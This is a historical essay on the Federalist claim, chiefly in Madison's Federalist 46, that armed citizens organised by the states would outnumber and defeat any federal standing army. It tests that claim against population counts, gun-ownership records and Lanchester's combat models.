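# The Federalist argument that state militias would outnumber any federal army

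## Why did Americans argue about armies and militias in 1787 and 1788?

The balance-of-force argument is the claim that a federal army in the United States could never tyrannize the country, because armed citizens led by their states would outnumber and defeat it. Supporters of the United States Constitution made the argument in 1787 and 1788, while the thirteen states were deciding whether to adopt the document. The best-known version is in James Madison's *The Federalist 46*, a newspaper essay of January 1788, which compared an army of at most 30,000 men with nearly half a million armed citizens. Madison was answering opponents of the Constitution, who had warned that it would let the new government keep an army in peacetime. Most Americans of that generation took such a warning seriously.

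### Soldiers by trade and citizens who drill

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguished two ways for a state to provide for its defence. It could maintain a standing army by paying some citizens to practise military exercises constantly, so that soldiering became their trade. Or it could form a militia by requiring all or some men of military age to drill occasionally while they kept working as farmers, smiths or weavers. Smith wrote that in a militia the character of the labourer "predominates over that of the soldier".

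A "standing" army is a permanent one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Armies Clause* recounts that English rulers before the seventeenth century raised armies for a particular war and then disbanded them. From about 1660, Britain also kept a substantial body of troops in peacetime, and its soldiers enlisted for long periods, which made military service a career.

Smith had no doubt that a standing army fought better than a militia. Its soldiers were more skilled with weapons, but he thought ready obedience mattered more in modern war. Militiamen answered to an officer only once a week or once a month and otherwise ran their own affairs, so he believed they would never obey as readily as soldiers who got up and went to bed on their officer's orders.

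Colonists brought the militia to America from England. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Militia Organization Clause*, every colony except Quaker Pennsylvania required able-bodied men to supply their own weapons and to drill. The colonies rarely called out the whole militia. Instead, officers recruited at the muster, the periodic assembly of the local militia. They asked for volunteers for a campaign, drafted more men if too few came forward, and sent the rest home. Militias drilled less often as the danger of attack receded, and North Carolina let its militia lapse for a quarter of a century. Some colonies gave extra training to some volunteers, such as the Minutemen of Massachusetts, and little to everyone else.

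"Militia" could mean either the companies that a state had enrolled and drilled or all the men it might call on. The distinction matters when counting the militia, because the second group was enormous and most of its men had barely been trained.

### The fear of standing armies

Americans inherited their dislike of standing armies from England, along with a set of stock examples. Julius Caesar used the army that the Roman republic had entrusted to him to destroy the republic. Oliver Cromwell, a general on Parliament's side in the English Civil War, later used Parliament's army to expel Parliament. Charles II kept 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and James II increased them to 30,000, figures that Alexander Hamilton cited in *The Federalist 26*. After the revolution of 1688 drove James from the throne, the English Bill of Rights made it unlawful to keep an army in peacetime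 without Parliament's consent.

The case against standing armies rested partly on a theory about what a military career does to a man. The English reformer James Burgh, in *Political Disquisitions* (1774), complained that British soldiers enlisted for life, lived in camps and barracks, and submitted to a discipline that amounted to slavery. Such men had lost the liberty that other subjects enjoyed, depended on the court, and had little reason to protect anyone else's freedom. A militiaman would soon "return and mix with the people again", so he had to think about how he would live among them. Burgh concluded that "No nation ever was enslaved but by an army." That exaggerates the history, but his reasoning concerns whose side soldiers are likely to take rather than how many of them there are.

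After its war with France ended in 1763, Britain kept around 10,000 troops in America and taxed the colonists to pay for them. Colonists who had read the English opposition writers saw the mere presence of these troops as a violation of their rights (Griffin Bovée, *Standing Armies*, 2018). In 1770 soldiers in Boston fired into a crowd and killed five people. The Declaration of Independence later took up this grievance, accusing George III of keeping standing armies among the colonists in peacetime without the consent of their legislatures (Congressional Research Service, *The Army Clause, Part 1*, 2024).

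Even the army that won independence caused alarm. In March 1783, with its officers unpaid and the war nearly over, an anonymous letter circulated in the camp at Newburgh, New York, urging them to act against Congress. George Washington went to the officers' meeting and talked them out of it. Five years later, in *Brutus 10*, a pseudonymous New York opponent of the Constitution argued that the country had been lucky in its general, and that a commander with Caesar's ambitions would probably have ended American liberty then. Brutus warned that rulers might use a large army to keep powers they had usurped, or that the army might overthrow the rulers and set up a government to suit its leader. Madison's argument mainly addresses the first danger, since he supposed an army wholly devoted to the federal government.

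Smith accepted that Caesar and Cromwell had shown the danger of armies, but he held that an army is safe where its commanders also hold the largest share of civil authority, since they would be attacking their own position if they turned on the government. He even thought such an army could favour liberty, because a ruler who feels secure can ignore noisy critics. But he was defending armies led by a king and his gentry, so his argument was of limited use to a republic that had just rid itself of a king.

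### What the Constitution proposed

Between 1781 and 1789 the United States operated under the Articles of Confederation, an agreement that left most power with the states. Congress could decide how many soldiers the country needed, but it had to ask each state to raise and equip its share. The states often sent their men late or sent too few. After the Revolutionary War, Congress cut the army to eighty men and a few officers. When Shays's Rebellion broke out in Massachusetts in 1786, Congress could not protect its own arsenal at Springfield, and many of the state's militiamen sided with the rebels.

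The Constitution drafted in Philadelphia in the summer of 1787 took the job of raising armies from the states and gave Congress the power to "raise and support armies" (Article I, section 8). Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts suggested capping the peacetime army at two or three thousand men. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey replied that nations generally prepare for war during peace and that some standing force might become unavoidable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024), the delegates rejected Gerry's motion and chose to limit how long Congress could fund an army at a time. The Constitution therefore sets no maximum size for the army, and Madison's later figure for the largest force the country could support was an estimate, not a legal limit.

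Control of the militia was harder to settle. George Mason of Virginia proposed that Congress should make uniform rules for it while the states kept the appointment of officers. Madison wanted full federal control, on the ground that the militia was a matter of national defence. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut warned that the states "would pine away to nothing" if they gave up so much. The convention ended close to Mason's proposal and divided the powers as follows:

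- Congress may organize, arm and discipline the militia ("discipline" here covers the system of drill as well as punishment).
- Congress may call the militia into federal service for three purposes: to execute federal law, to suppress insurrections and to repel invasions. It governs whatever part is then in service.
- The states appoint the officers and train the men, following the system that Congress lays down. They also command the militia whenever it is not in federal service.

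Madison had gone to Philadelphia hoping for a militia under federal control, but the convention left the appointment of its officers to the states. Within a few months he was telling New Yorkers that these state-appointed officers would help to make federal tyranny impossible.

### Federalists and Anti-Federalists

The Constitution could take effect only if elected state conventions approved it, which meant what W. W. Norton's *The Fight for Ratification* calls thirteen separate campaigns. Its supporters, who called themselves Federalists, wanted a stronger national government. On military questions, they pointed to hostile powers nearby: British troops still holding posts on American soil, the Spanish in Florida, and Native American nations on the frontier.

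The Constitution's opponents are known as Anti-Federalists, a name many of them disliked. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution traces the names of both sides to an earlier quarrel over the Impost of 1783, a proposal to stabilise Congress's finances, which "Federal men" supported and "Anti-Federal men" opposed. In 1787 the Constitution's opponents protested that they were the true federalists, because they were defending a confederation of states against people who wanted to merge it into a single government. Their claim had some merit, but many newspaper printers favoured the other side and the name stuck. They did not form a party with a programme. They wrote separately, objected to different things and proposed different remedies. Besides Brutus, the most important critics on military questions were the anonymous "Federal Farmer" and two Virginians, Mason and Patrick Henry.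 Mason and Gerry were among the three delegates who stayed in Philadelphia to the end and refused to sign, and all three gave the lack of a check on peacetime armies as one of their reasons.

*The Federalist* is the best-known work of the ratification campaign. According to the Library of Congress, it consists of 85 essays that Hamilton, Madison and John Jay published in New York newspapers between October 1787 and May 1788, under the shared pen name "Publius", to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Editors at the University of Louisville count six essays that answer the fear of standing armies. Judges and historians have since treated the series as a guide to what the framers intended, though according to EBSCO's *Publication of The Federalist*, it probably did little to change the result. The three men had good reason to make the proposed government look harmless, so their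 military estimates deserve caution.

### What would stop the army?

The two sides were closer on armies than their language suggests, and hardly anyone proposed to do without soldiers altogether. At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, Madison called a standing army "one of the greatest mischiefs that can possibly happen" (*Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention*, reprinted in The Founders' Constitution). Brutus accepted that the country needed garrisons on the frontier and guards for its arsenals, and that Congress might have to raise troops before an expected invasion.

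Americans disagreed about who should be able to refuse Congress an army. *Brutus, no. 9* pointed out that under the Articles of Confederation, nine of the thirteen states had to agree before Congress could raise troops, and the state legislatures then had to find the men. A legislature that suspected Congress of bad intentions could decline. The Constitution removed both requirements. Ordinary majorities in the two houses, with the President's assent, could create an army of any size without the states' help. Brutus offered to drop his entire objection on this point if the old restrictions were restored. His next essay suggested another safeguard, requiring the consent of two thirds of both houses for any peacetime force.

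If Congress could raise an army without the states, then, what would stop it from turning that army on the states?

Federalists answered that voters could remove the representatives who held the power to raise armies, whereas the English had feared a king who held it for life. They also argued that an army would need a fresh vote of funds at least every two years and would cost more than the country could easily pay. In Virginia, Madison added that a government able to call on the whole militia would have little need of a standing army.

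All of these answers rely on the federal government staying within its limits, or on voters noticing in time when it does not. Critics could reply that constitutions had failed before, in Rome and in England. In the balance-of-force argument, Madison granted this point and asked readers to imagine that the people had kept electing traitors for years, that these men had built the largest army the country could bear, and that the army was entirely loyal to them. He maintained that even then the states, "with the people on their side", could defeat it.

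## What exactly did the Federalists claim?

The comparison of armies takes up part of one paragraph near the end of *The Federalist 46*, which appeared in the *New York Packet* on 29 January 1788. Madison spent most of the essay on whether Americans would feel more attached to the federal government or to their states, and on which government could better obstruct the other. He thought the states would win on both counts. They had more offices to give out and handled the business people knew best, and a voter was more likely to have friends and relations in a state government. He recalled that enthusiasm for the early Congresses had soon faded during the Revolutionary War and people had turned back to their own states.

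He also thought a state could resist without fighting. Its people could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, its governor could express disapproval, and its legislature could devise legal obstacles. One large state could cause serious trouble this way, and several neighbouring states acting together could create obstructions that the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter". His argument about the balance of force applies only if these measures failed and the states took up arms.

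### Six premises

Madison did not number his steps. In the order that makes the reasoning easiest to follow, they are:

1. An army has a maximum size. No country can keep more than a hundredth of its people in a standing army, or a twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States that meant 25,000 to 30,000 men.
2. The armed citizenry is far larger. Nearly half a million citizens would take the field with weapons in their hands.
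3. The militia's officers come from the states. State governments appoint them from among the militiamen, so the officers are attached both to their state and to the men they lead.
4. The states would act together. A federal attack on the authority of the states would alarm all of them, and they would plan a common resistance as the colonies had against Britain.
5. Citizens would fight for their own liberties, under governments that they liked and trusted.
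6. People would notice a long military build-up and stop it first. For the plot to succeed, voters would have to elect traitors for years without a break, and the states would have to watch the army grow and go on supplying it.

If Madison's figures were right, premises 1 and 2 mean that every federal soldier would face roughly seventeen to twenty armed citizens. But half a million men scattered over thirteen states cannot fight as an army until someone assembles and commands them, so he also needed premises 3 and 4. He seems to have thought these mattered more than the weapons. In Europe, he wrote, kings kept the largest armies they could afford and were afraid to let their subjects have arms. Those subjects might free themselves with arms alone. If they also had local governments that they had chosen, and officers loyal to those governments, he was certain that "the throne of every tyranny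 in Europe would be speedily overturned".

Premise 4 has the least support. Madison's evidence was the Revolution, when the colonies had combined against Britain, though many colonists had sided with the king. He thought Americans would have better odds the second time, because Britain had been the more numerous part of an empire attacking the less numerous part, whereas a federal usurper would have only "a few representatives of the people" against everyone else. But this assumes that the federal government would threaten all the states at once. A sensible usurper would start with one unpopular state and reassure the other twelve. Madison knew that opposition could be regional, since a page earlier he had discussed federal measures that were unpopular only "in particular States", but he did not expect opposition to an attack on state authority to be limited in this way.

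### The worst case

Madison thought premise 6 was enough to settle the matter. He compared the fear of a long, unnoticed build-up to "the incoherent dreams of a delirious jealousy". He then gave the premise up for the sake of argument and granted his opponents their large and loyal army: "Extravagant as the supposition is, let it however be made." Premise 6 is therefore a reason to think the danger would never arise, and premises 1 to 5 are separate reasons to think the states would win if it did.

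Madison granted that the army would be completely devoted to the federal government, so his military argument does not depend on federal soldiers deserting, disobeying or changing sides. He conceded much less about the states' side. He did not suppose that the government had disarmed the militia, that militia officers had gone over to the enemy, that a state had stayed neutral, or that many citizens had joined the usurpers.

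Madison expected the same voters and state governments that had let the army grow to rise together as soon as it moved. They might, since people may tolerate preparations they do not understand and still fight when soldiers arrive. But a public that had kept choosing these leaders might include many who approved of them, and state officials who had watched quietly for years might not be suited to leading a war. Madison treated premises 4, 5 and 6 as independent, but whatever made premise 6 fail could easily weaken the other two.

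### The closing dilemma

Near the end of the essay, Madison summarized his case in a form that he said "appears altogether conclusive". If the structure of the federal government made it sufficiently dependent on the people, that dependence would restrain it from schemes its constituents disliked. If not, the government would lack the people's confidence, and the states would easily defeat its schemes with the people's support.

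A government either is sufficiently dependent on the people or is not, so Madison's two cases cover every possibility. The problem is what he inferred from each.

A government that depends on the people answers to a majority, or to whichever voters decide elections. It has strong reason to avoid measures that those voters hate, but much less reason to avoid measures that they like and a minority hates. If three fifths of the country wants to use the army against the other two fifths, the government is dependent on the people in Madison's sense, and nothing restrains it.

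In the second case Madison moved from "not dependent" to "not trusted" without an argument. A government that voters can no longer remove may still be popular with many of them, as a victorious general often is. Madison had allowed, earlier in the essay, that the people might come to prefer the federal government if it proved much the better administrator. He thought the states would have little to fear even then, because federal power could only be useful "within a certain sphere". That claim is about good administration, and it does little to show that the states would be safe from a popular government that wants to go beyond its sphere.

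The militia's advantage also depends on how the people divide. Madison's figures were 30,000 soldiers and half a million militiamen. Suppose one militiaman is worth one soldier. If four fifths of the militia stay at home, the remaining 100,000 still outnumber the army by more than three to one. The advantage shrinks much faster if some of the militia join the army. When 47 in every hundred militiamen side with the government and the rest oppose it, each side has 265,000 men. So the argument holds even if most of the militia stay at home, but if the militia split evenly, the army gives the government the larger force.

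A later Federalist essay, *Foreign Spectator VIII*, came close to naming the missing case. Published in a Philadelphia newspaper in November 1788, it argued that corruption could not build up in a Congress that the people frequently changed, "except the people themselves are thoroughly corrupted", but it did not discuss that exception further.

### Did the people need the states?

A month before Madison's essay, Hamilton had explained in *The Federalist 28* what state governments would contribute to such a war. If the rulers of a single state seized unlawful power, he argued, the citizens would have to "rush tumultuously to arms, without concert, without system, without resource", because the state's districts have no governments of their own. The rulers could then crush them before they organized. Against a federal usurper, state legislators would already be in place to organize the citizens.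 They would be harder to deceive than the general public and would see the danger sooner. They would also have officials under them and the confidence of the people, and could agree on a plan with the other states and combine their forces.

Hamilton also made an argument about distance, which Madison did not. If the federal army subdued one state, distant states could raise fresh troops. The army would have to leave to fight them, and resistance would revive in the first state. On this account, the army would fail even if the citizens never won a pitched battle, because it would be too small to be everywhere at once.

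Hamilton attached a condition, that citizens must "understand their rights" and be disposed to defend them. Earlier in the same essay, he argued that the federal government might need regular troops to put down a rebellion. Militia from elsewhere could handle a small disturbance in part of a state, but a rising that spread through a whole state might call for "a different kind of force". Massachusetts had recently raised troops for this reason. Hamilton therefore wanted a government that could defeat one state but not all thirteen. The two aims are compatible, but whether the army wins depends on whether the other states regard the first as a rebel or a victim. He offered no test for telling the two apart and trusted the people to support the right side.

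In the Massachusetts ratifying convention on 23 January 1788, Theophilus Parsons made a similar argument. He said a federal government that usurped power would confront thirteen organized state legislatures, not farmers and merchants busy with their own work. But he thought people could also resist without weapons. Anyone who disobeyed an unlawful federal act would face a jury of fellow citizens, who would acquit him.

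Noah Webster, later famous for his dictionary, barely mentioned the states in his version of the argument. In his October 1787 pamphlet *An Examination into the Leading Principles of the Federal Constitution*, he argued that an army can govern only if it is stronger than any force the people can command. "Before a standing army can rule, the people must be disarmed", he wrote, as they were in almost every kingdom in Europe. Americans, he argued, were armed and together stronger than any regular troops Congress could raise. He expected "jealousy", meaning suspicion of those in power, to give them the will to resist.

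Webster's argument did not depend on state officers or legislatures, and he distrusted the states. Writing as A Citizen of America, he complained that "our boasted state sovereignties" constantly put liberty and property at risk, because a rich and well-armed state could force its weaker neighbours to pay tribute. He was describing the country under the Articles of Confederation, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with Madison's picture of thirteen governments coming to each other's aid.

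Webster left the states out of his argument, and he partly admitted the problem this created. An armed public with nobody to speak for it would resist good laws as well as bad ones. He predicted that Americans would resist ten just measures for every unjust one that Congress managed to enforce. Madison had an answer, since he expected local governments to "collect the national will" before anyone fought. Webster had no answer, and he may later have felt that he had gone too far. In his own copy of the pamphlet, he crossed out the two sentences in which he had called Congress's powers "little more than nominal" and placed all real power in the people.

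Webster based his theory on property rather than weapons. He believed that power follows property, and that Americans were free because so many of them owned land. He thought laws that let a family keep its estates together for generations were more dangerous than a standing army. If he was right, a country could lose its security through the concentration of wealth even if every citizen still owned a musket.

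Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant who wrote several series of essays supporting the Constitution, used both versions. In February 1788, as "A Pennsylvanian", he wrote that the "unlimited power of the sword" was in the hands of the people, not the federal or state governments. A week later, in an essay reprinted in *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* (Wisconsin Historical Society Press, 2019), he argued that the federal government was "surely less powerful than the state governments combined". He used both versions because some of his readers feared for their own rights and others for the powers of their state.

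These writers also read each other's work. Halbrook and Kopel (1999), in *Tench Coxe and the Right to Keep and Bear Arms, 1787-1823*, report that Madison passed Coxe's early essays to Hamilton and sent Coxe *The Federalist 46* before Coxe wrote about the power of the sword. The two lawyers use this history to argue that the Second Amendment protects an individual right. The exchange also makes the agreement among Federalists weaker evidence than it looks, because they were sharing one argument.

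### The whole people or a trained corps?

Madison counted every armed citizen, but Hamilton, in *The Federalist 29* (9 January 1788), doubted that most of them would ever be much use as soldiers. He wrote that training the whole militia would be "as futile as it would be injurious", because military skill takes far more than a week to acquire and the lost labour would, by his estimate, cost the country nearly as much each year as the civil governments of all the states. He thought ordinary citizens could be asked at most to own proper weapons and turn up once or twice a year to show them.

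In Federalist No. 29, Hamilton proposed training "a select corps of moderate extent" instead of the whole militia. He argued that an army could never threaten liberty while a large body of citizens stood ready to defend their rights and was "little if at all inferior" to the soldiers in discipline and the use of arms. He called this the best possible security against a standing army.

Hamilton's argument differs from Madison's. Hamilton wanted citizens who could match regular soldiers, and to get them he would have left most of Madison's half million militiamen untrained. In the same passage he described the trained men as a "corps of moderate extent" and as "a large body of citizens", and he never said how many he had in mind. The two arguments are compatible if the trained corps holds the army off while the untrained majority gathers behind it, but neither man proposed this.

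A smaller force also makes the argument depend more on premise 3, because a usurper who could hardly corrupt half a million men might win over the officers of a few thousand. Critics of the Constitution feared such a select militia. Hamilton replied that its members would mix with their neighbours every day and share their feelings, and that the states' power to appoint the officers would "always secure to them a preponderating influence". The Foreign Spectator, who also preferred a select body to "a multitude of ordinary militia", called the states' control of appointments and training "a perfect security".

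Hamilton found the idea of tyranny by militia absurd for another reason. He argued that a government with an army fit for despotism would not need the militia. If it had no army, militiamen ordered on a long march to enslave other Americans would turn on whoever had sent them. He did not consider a divided country, where the government has both an army and willing militiamen, and Madison left this case out of his dilemma too. Yet in *The Federalist 28* Hamilton had counted on citizens from peaceful districts to march against insurgents, so he believed Americans would fight other Americans when they thought the cause was good.

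### Could the army exist, and how large could it grow?

Theodore Sedgwick, a lawyer from western Massachusetts, challenged the supposition that a federal army could be raised to enslave the country. He spoke at the Massachusetts convention on 24 January 1788, five days before Madison granted that supposition in *The Federalist 46*. Sedgwick argued that the recruits would have to come from "the freemen of the United States" and would know what the army was for. He asked whether such men would enlist to enslave "themselves and their brethren", and then whether such an army, if it existed, could subdue a nation of free men with weapons.

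Sedgwick first asked whether the soldiers would be willing to serve. If they would not, the size of the militia hardly matters. But he assumed that recruits would know the army's purpose when they joined. A government would more likely enlist them to guard the frontier and give them other orders years later. By then, if James Burgh was right about the effects of barracks life, they would have lost much of their sympathy for civilians. Madison's version is less open to this objection because he assumed that the soldiers would obey.

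The Federalists also disagreed about whether their argument needed a limit on the army's size. Coxe thought it did not. In his essay of 20 February 1788, which Halbrook and Kopel quote, he called the militia "tremendous and irresistible" when compared with "any possible army". He had been more careful the previous autumn, when he wrote that the militia would "generally be sufficient to over-awe" regular troops. He did not explain in either essay why the army's size should not matter. Madison claimed only that the militia could defeat an army of 30,000. He said nothing about an army of 300,000 because he believed the country could not support one.

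Hamilton gave no figure, but he considered what would happen as the country grew. "For a long time to come", he wrote, it could not maintain a large army, and as its means increased, "the population and natural strength of the community" would increase in proportion. A richer federal government would therefore face more citizens, and the balance of strength would stay roughly the same. This is a stronger claim than Madison's, because it is meant to hold beyond 1788. It also assumes, though neither man said so, that the wealth that pays for an army will grow no faster than the number of people who could resist it, or that the extra money will buy no extra strength.

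## Were Madison's numbers right, and would they have won the fight?

Madison took his limit on the size of an army from "the best computation" and did not say who had made it. The limit was a commonplace. Adam Smith wrote in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a modern European country could employ no more than a hundredth of its inhabitants as soldiers without ruining itself, and he introduced the figure with "it is commonly computed". Edward Gibbon gave the same fraction that year in *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* and credited it to "the ablest politicians". Neither man said who had done the calculation or gave any supporting figures.

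### Why one in a hundred?

Smith gave an economic reason for the limit. Soldiers produce nothing, so other people have to feed, clothe and arm them. Those people must first keep themselves at the standard their position requires, then pay for judges, tax collectors and the rest of the government. Only what they have left can support an army. If the average inhabitant can spare *s* a year after these expenses, and a soldier costs *c* a year, the largest army a country can afford, as a share of its population, is *s*/*c*. A limit of one in a hundred means that a hundred people together can spare just enough to support one soldier.

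Smith did not state the limit as a formula, but writing it as one shows how much it could vary. The limit rises when people become richer or accept being poorer, and when soldiers cost less. Later armies far exceeded a hundredth of the population. A hundredth was probably a high estimate for the United States in 1788, whose Congress had been unable to pay the army that won the Revolutionary War.

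Smith thought the limit had not applied to earlier peoples. In the small farming states of ancient Greece, a fourth or a fifth of the whole people considered themselves soldiers and sometimes took the field. Farmers could leave after sowing and return for the harvest, because the crops grew without them, but a weaver or blacksmith earned nothing once he left his workshop. Wars had also become longer, with several campaigns that each took most of a year, and hardly anyone could serve that long at his own expense. Once a country had many craftsmen and fought long wars, it had to pay its soldiers, and the limit of a hundredth of the people applied.

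This reasoning applies to the militia as well as the army. Half a million men would have been a sixth of a population of three million, nearly seventeen times the share that Smith's rule allowed. The states could have kept them all under arms for a few weeks in summer, but not for a year, for the same reason that the federal government could not have kept a larger army. Brian DeLay's *The Myth of Continuity in American Gun Culture* (2025) puts rural farming families at around 95 percent of the colonial population, so most militiamen were farmers who could leave home between sowing and harvest. In a war lasting several years, the states could have kept only a fraction of them in the field. Madison compared the number of soldiers that a government could pay all year with the number of farmers who might turn out for a month.

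### How many militiamen?

Madison said that a hundredth of "the whole number of souls" was the same as a twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. That is true only if those able to bear arms are a quarter of the population. Smith had put men of military age at "about a fourth or a fifth part". If an army of 25,000 to 30,000 is a hundredth of the population, the population is 2.5 to 3 million, and a quarter of that is 625,000 to 750,000 men. Madison claimed only "near half a million", which is between a fifth and a third fewer, and he did not explain the difference.

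Madison may have left out Black inhabitants, as Henry Knox, the Secretary of War, did in a 1790 plan. In *Organization of the Militia*, Knox assumed three million inhabitants and subtracted half a million "for blacks". A fifth of the remaining 2.5 million, using the lower of Smith's two fractions, is exactly half a million. This matches Madison's figure, but it is a guess that he reached it this way.

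Knox deducted another half million people for the thinly settled parts of the country, which needed their men at home. He estimated that a fifth of the remaining two million, or 400,000, were men aged 18 to 60. He then subtracted 50,000 sailors and 25,000 men whom the states would probably exempt, including members of some religious sects, which left 325,000. A quarter of those were over 45, and he wanted them to serve only if there was an invasion or a rebellion. Knox's militia would have outnumbered an army of 30,000 by about eleven to one, compared with about seventeen to one for Madison's.

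Madison and Knox both worked without a census, and both set the population too low. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *An Eighteenth-Century Gun Culture Shaped by Constraints* (2023) gives about 2.5 million people by 1776 and almost 4 million in 1790, when the United States took its first census. With four million people, Smith's rule would allow an army of 40,000, and a quarter of the population would be a million. Leaving out a fifth of that million for the Black population gives 800,000, or twenty militiamen for each soldier. A mistake about the total population hardly affects this ratio, because the army and the militia both grow in step with the population, although mistakes about who would serve affect it a great deal.

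### The people Madison did not count

The largest group of men Madison left out were enslaved. People of African descent made up nearly a fifth of the population of the thirteen colonies in 1775, according to DeLay, and most of them were slaves. Southern laws kept weapons from them. The historian Robert Churchill quotes Virginia's slave code of 1785, which provided that "no slave shall keep any arms whatever".

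Madison's rule for the army's size allowed one soldier for every hundred "souls", enslaved or free. The labour of enslaved people therefore helped to pay for the army he imagined, but he did not count them among the people who might fight it.

Slavery affects more than the total. DeLay argues that white colonists owned so many guns partly because they needed them to hold other people in slavery, and South Carolina, where most of the population was enslaved, was among the best-armed colonies. Militiamen who marched from South Carolina to help New York would have left their own plantations unguarded. Many would have refused to go, or their state would have refused to send them. A federal army might also have found recruits among the enslaved people they left behind. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the last royal governor of Virginia, had offered freedom to the slaves of rebels if they would fight for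 the king, and hundreds of men joined him. Madison, a Virginia slaveholder, described the contest as one between "a few representatives of the people" and "the people themselves", which was plainly untrue in a state where a third or more of the inhabitants were slaves.

The count also left out Native nations. DeLay thinks those east of the Mississippi owned more guns per person than the colonists did. They had little reason to defend state governments whose citizens were settling on their land, and several had fought on the British side in the Revolutionary War.

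### How many had a gun that worked?

Madison wrote that his half million militiamen had "arms in their hands". Historians have tried to check this against probate inventories, which list what people owned when they died, and militia returns, in which officers reported how many men and weapons they had.

Lindgren (2002) found guns in 54 percent of 813 men's estate inventories from 1774. The Duke Center for Firearms Law used research by the historian Kevin Sweeney to tabulate a larger set of 3,029 inventories from across the eighteenth century, and 46 percent listed at least one gun. The appraisers described about a fifth of the guns as old. The true rate of gun ownership was probably higher, because inventories presumably left out some possessions. Only 79 percent of those in Lindgren's sample listed any clothes. Lindgren was correcting Michael Bellesiles, whose book *Arming America* had claimed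 that only about 15 percent of early Americans owned guns. Bellesiles had miscounted records and cited some that did not exist.

Guns in half the houses could still leave most men without one, because a house might contain a father, two grown sons and one musket. DeLay estimates that the colonies had 150,000 to 200,000 guns on the eve of the Revolution, enough for at most a third of adult white men. He has been an expert witness for governments defending gun laws, and the number of guns in early America is still disputed in American court cases. But he also accepts that the colonists were remarkably well armed for their time. The war then brought in foreign muskets and wore out others.

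Americans could not easily have made enough guns to cover a shortage. A gunsmith needed a week to build a musket from scratch. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law, the account book of one gunsmith in Deerfield, Massachusetts, lists three new guns and 452 repairs between 1768 and 1788. Most new guns came from England. In 1794 a House committee under William Branch Giles concluded in its *Report on the Militia of the United States* that the militia still lacked an adequate source of arms.

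The shortage was much worse in some states than in others. A 1775 return from Massachusetts listed 21,549 guns for a militia of perhaps 30,000 men, enough for about 70 percent of them. Churchill found that 265 militiamen at Danvers, in the same state, brought 228 muskets to their muster in 1797. But in Pennsylvania, only about a third of inventories from before independence included a gun, and according to *A Want of Arms in Pennsylvania* (2014), guns fit for military use were especially scarce there. In the middle of the eighteenth century, an observer described North Carolina's militia as "not near half-armed".

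The federal government did not know the national total. In his *Special Message* of January 1803, President Jefferson told the House of Representatives that the militia returns he had received covered "but a small proportion of the whole". Three years later he reported that Maryland and Delaware seemed never to have sent a return. William Merkel's *Mandatory Gun Ownership, the Militia Census of 1806, and Background Assumptions* (2007) counts about 204,200 muskets and 52,900 rifles in the incomplete national return of 1806.

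Churchill thinks such returns were far too low. By the end of 1809, Virginia had issued 21,767 sets of public arms, but its return listed fewer than 14,000 muskets in the whole state. If the return were right, Virginians had no private muskets and had lost a third of the public ones. Merkel answers that Joseph Varnum, the congressman who reported the national total, had thirty years' experience in the militia and would have known about a serious undercount. Churchill replies that Varnum could know only what local officers reported to him. Churchill has the stronger case because of the Virginia figures, but we cannot tell from them how many guns the other states failed to report.

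In 1788, roughly 165,000 of Madison's half million men would have had guns at DeLay's rate of one third, and roughly 350,000 at the 70 percent rate from Massachusetts. That is between five and twelve armed men for each soldier in an army of 30,000.

The militias would also have needed powder. In April 1775, Benedict Arnold's volunteers in New Haven had guns but no ammunition, and Arnold had to threaten to break into the town's powderhouse before local leaders would open it. Lindgren tells the story to correct Bellesiles, who had described the volunteers as short of guns. The story also gives some support to Madison's view that citizens needed the help of their own governments, since those governments often kept the powder.

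### Do numbers win battles?

If the militia outnumbered the army by five to one, or by seventeen to one, its chances of winning would still depend on how much better a regular soldier fought than a militiaman, and on how far numbers can make up for skill. Nobody in 1788 had a way to calculate this. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple models that are still in use.

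In the first, every soldier can aim at any enemy in range. The rate at which one side loses men then depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how well they shoot. Call the number of regulars *R* and the number of militiamen *M*. If each regular puts *r* militiamen out of action per hour, and each militiaman puts *m* regulars out of action per hour, then:

d*M*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*mM*

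Multiplying the first equation by *mM* and the second by *rR* makes their right-hand sides identical, so *rR*² − *mM*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, the regulars still have men left when the militia has none, and if it is negative, the militia wins. Each side's strength is therefore the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number, which is why this is called the square law.

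A larger force's advantage here grows faster than its numbers because it fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more men. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), an army needs to be four times as effective to hold off an enemy with twice its numbers.

In the other model, the linear law, extra men help less. When soldiers fight hand to hand, only those in contact with the enemy can strike, and the rest wait behind them. When soldiers fire blindly into an area, a larger force offers more targets. In either case, each side's losses depend on both *R* and *M*. The quantity *rR* − *mM* stays constant, so strength is quality multiplied by number. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that an army can make up for poor fighting skill by adding a fairly small number of soldiers under the square law, but not under the linear law.

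The table shows how many militiamen each regular would have to be worth for 30,000 regulars to fight a militia to a draw.

| Militiamen who fight | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (Madison's figure) | 17 | 278 |
| 325,000 (Knox's figure) | 11 | 117 |
| 167,000 (a third of Madison's figure) | 5.6 | 31 |
| 50,000 (a tenth of Madison's figure) | 1.7 | 2.8 |

It is hard to believe that a regular soldier with a musket was worth seventeen farmers with muskets, let alone 278. If Madison's whole militia had appeared on one battlefield, it would have won under either law. But a regular may well have been worth two or three militiamen, so the army might have won if only a tenth of the militia had appeared.

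Under the square law, a militia that loses half its men before the battle keeps only a quarter of its strength, and training the remaining men to fight twice as well restores it only to half of the original. Madison calculated how many men there were in total, but he would have done better to estimate how many would gather in the same place in the same week.

The square law also shows how much Madison's argument depended on his assumption that the states would act together. If the half million men were spread evenly over thirteen states, each state would have about 38,500. To beat the states one at a time, each regular would have to be as effective as about 21 militiamen, instead of the 278 needed against the combined force. Fighting separately would therefore reduce the states' combined strength by twelve thirteenths, even if every man turned out and fought. Under the linear law it would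 not reduce their strength at all, because men who cannot reach the enemy are no use in one large army either.

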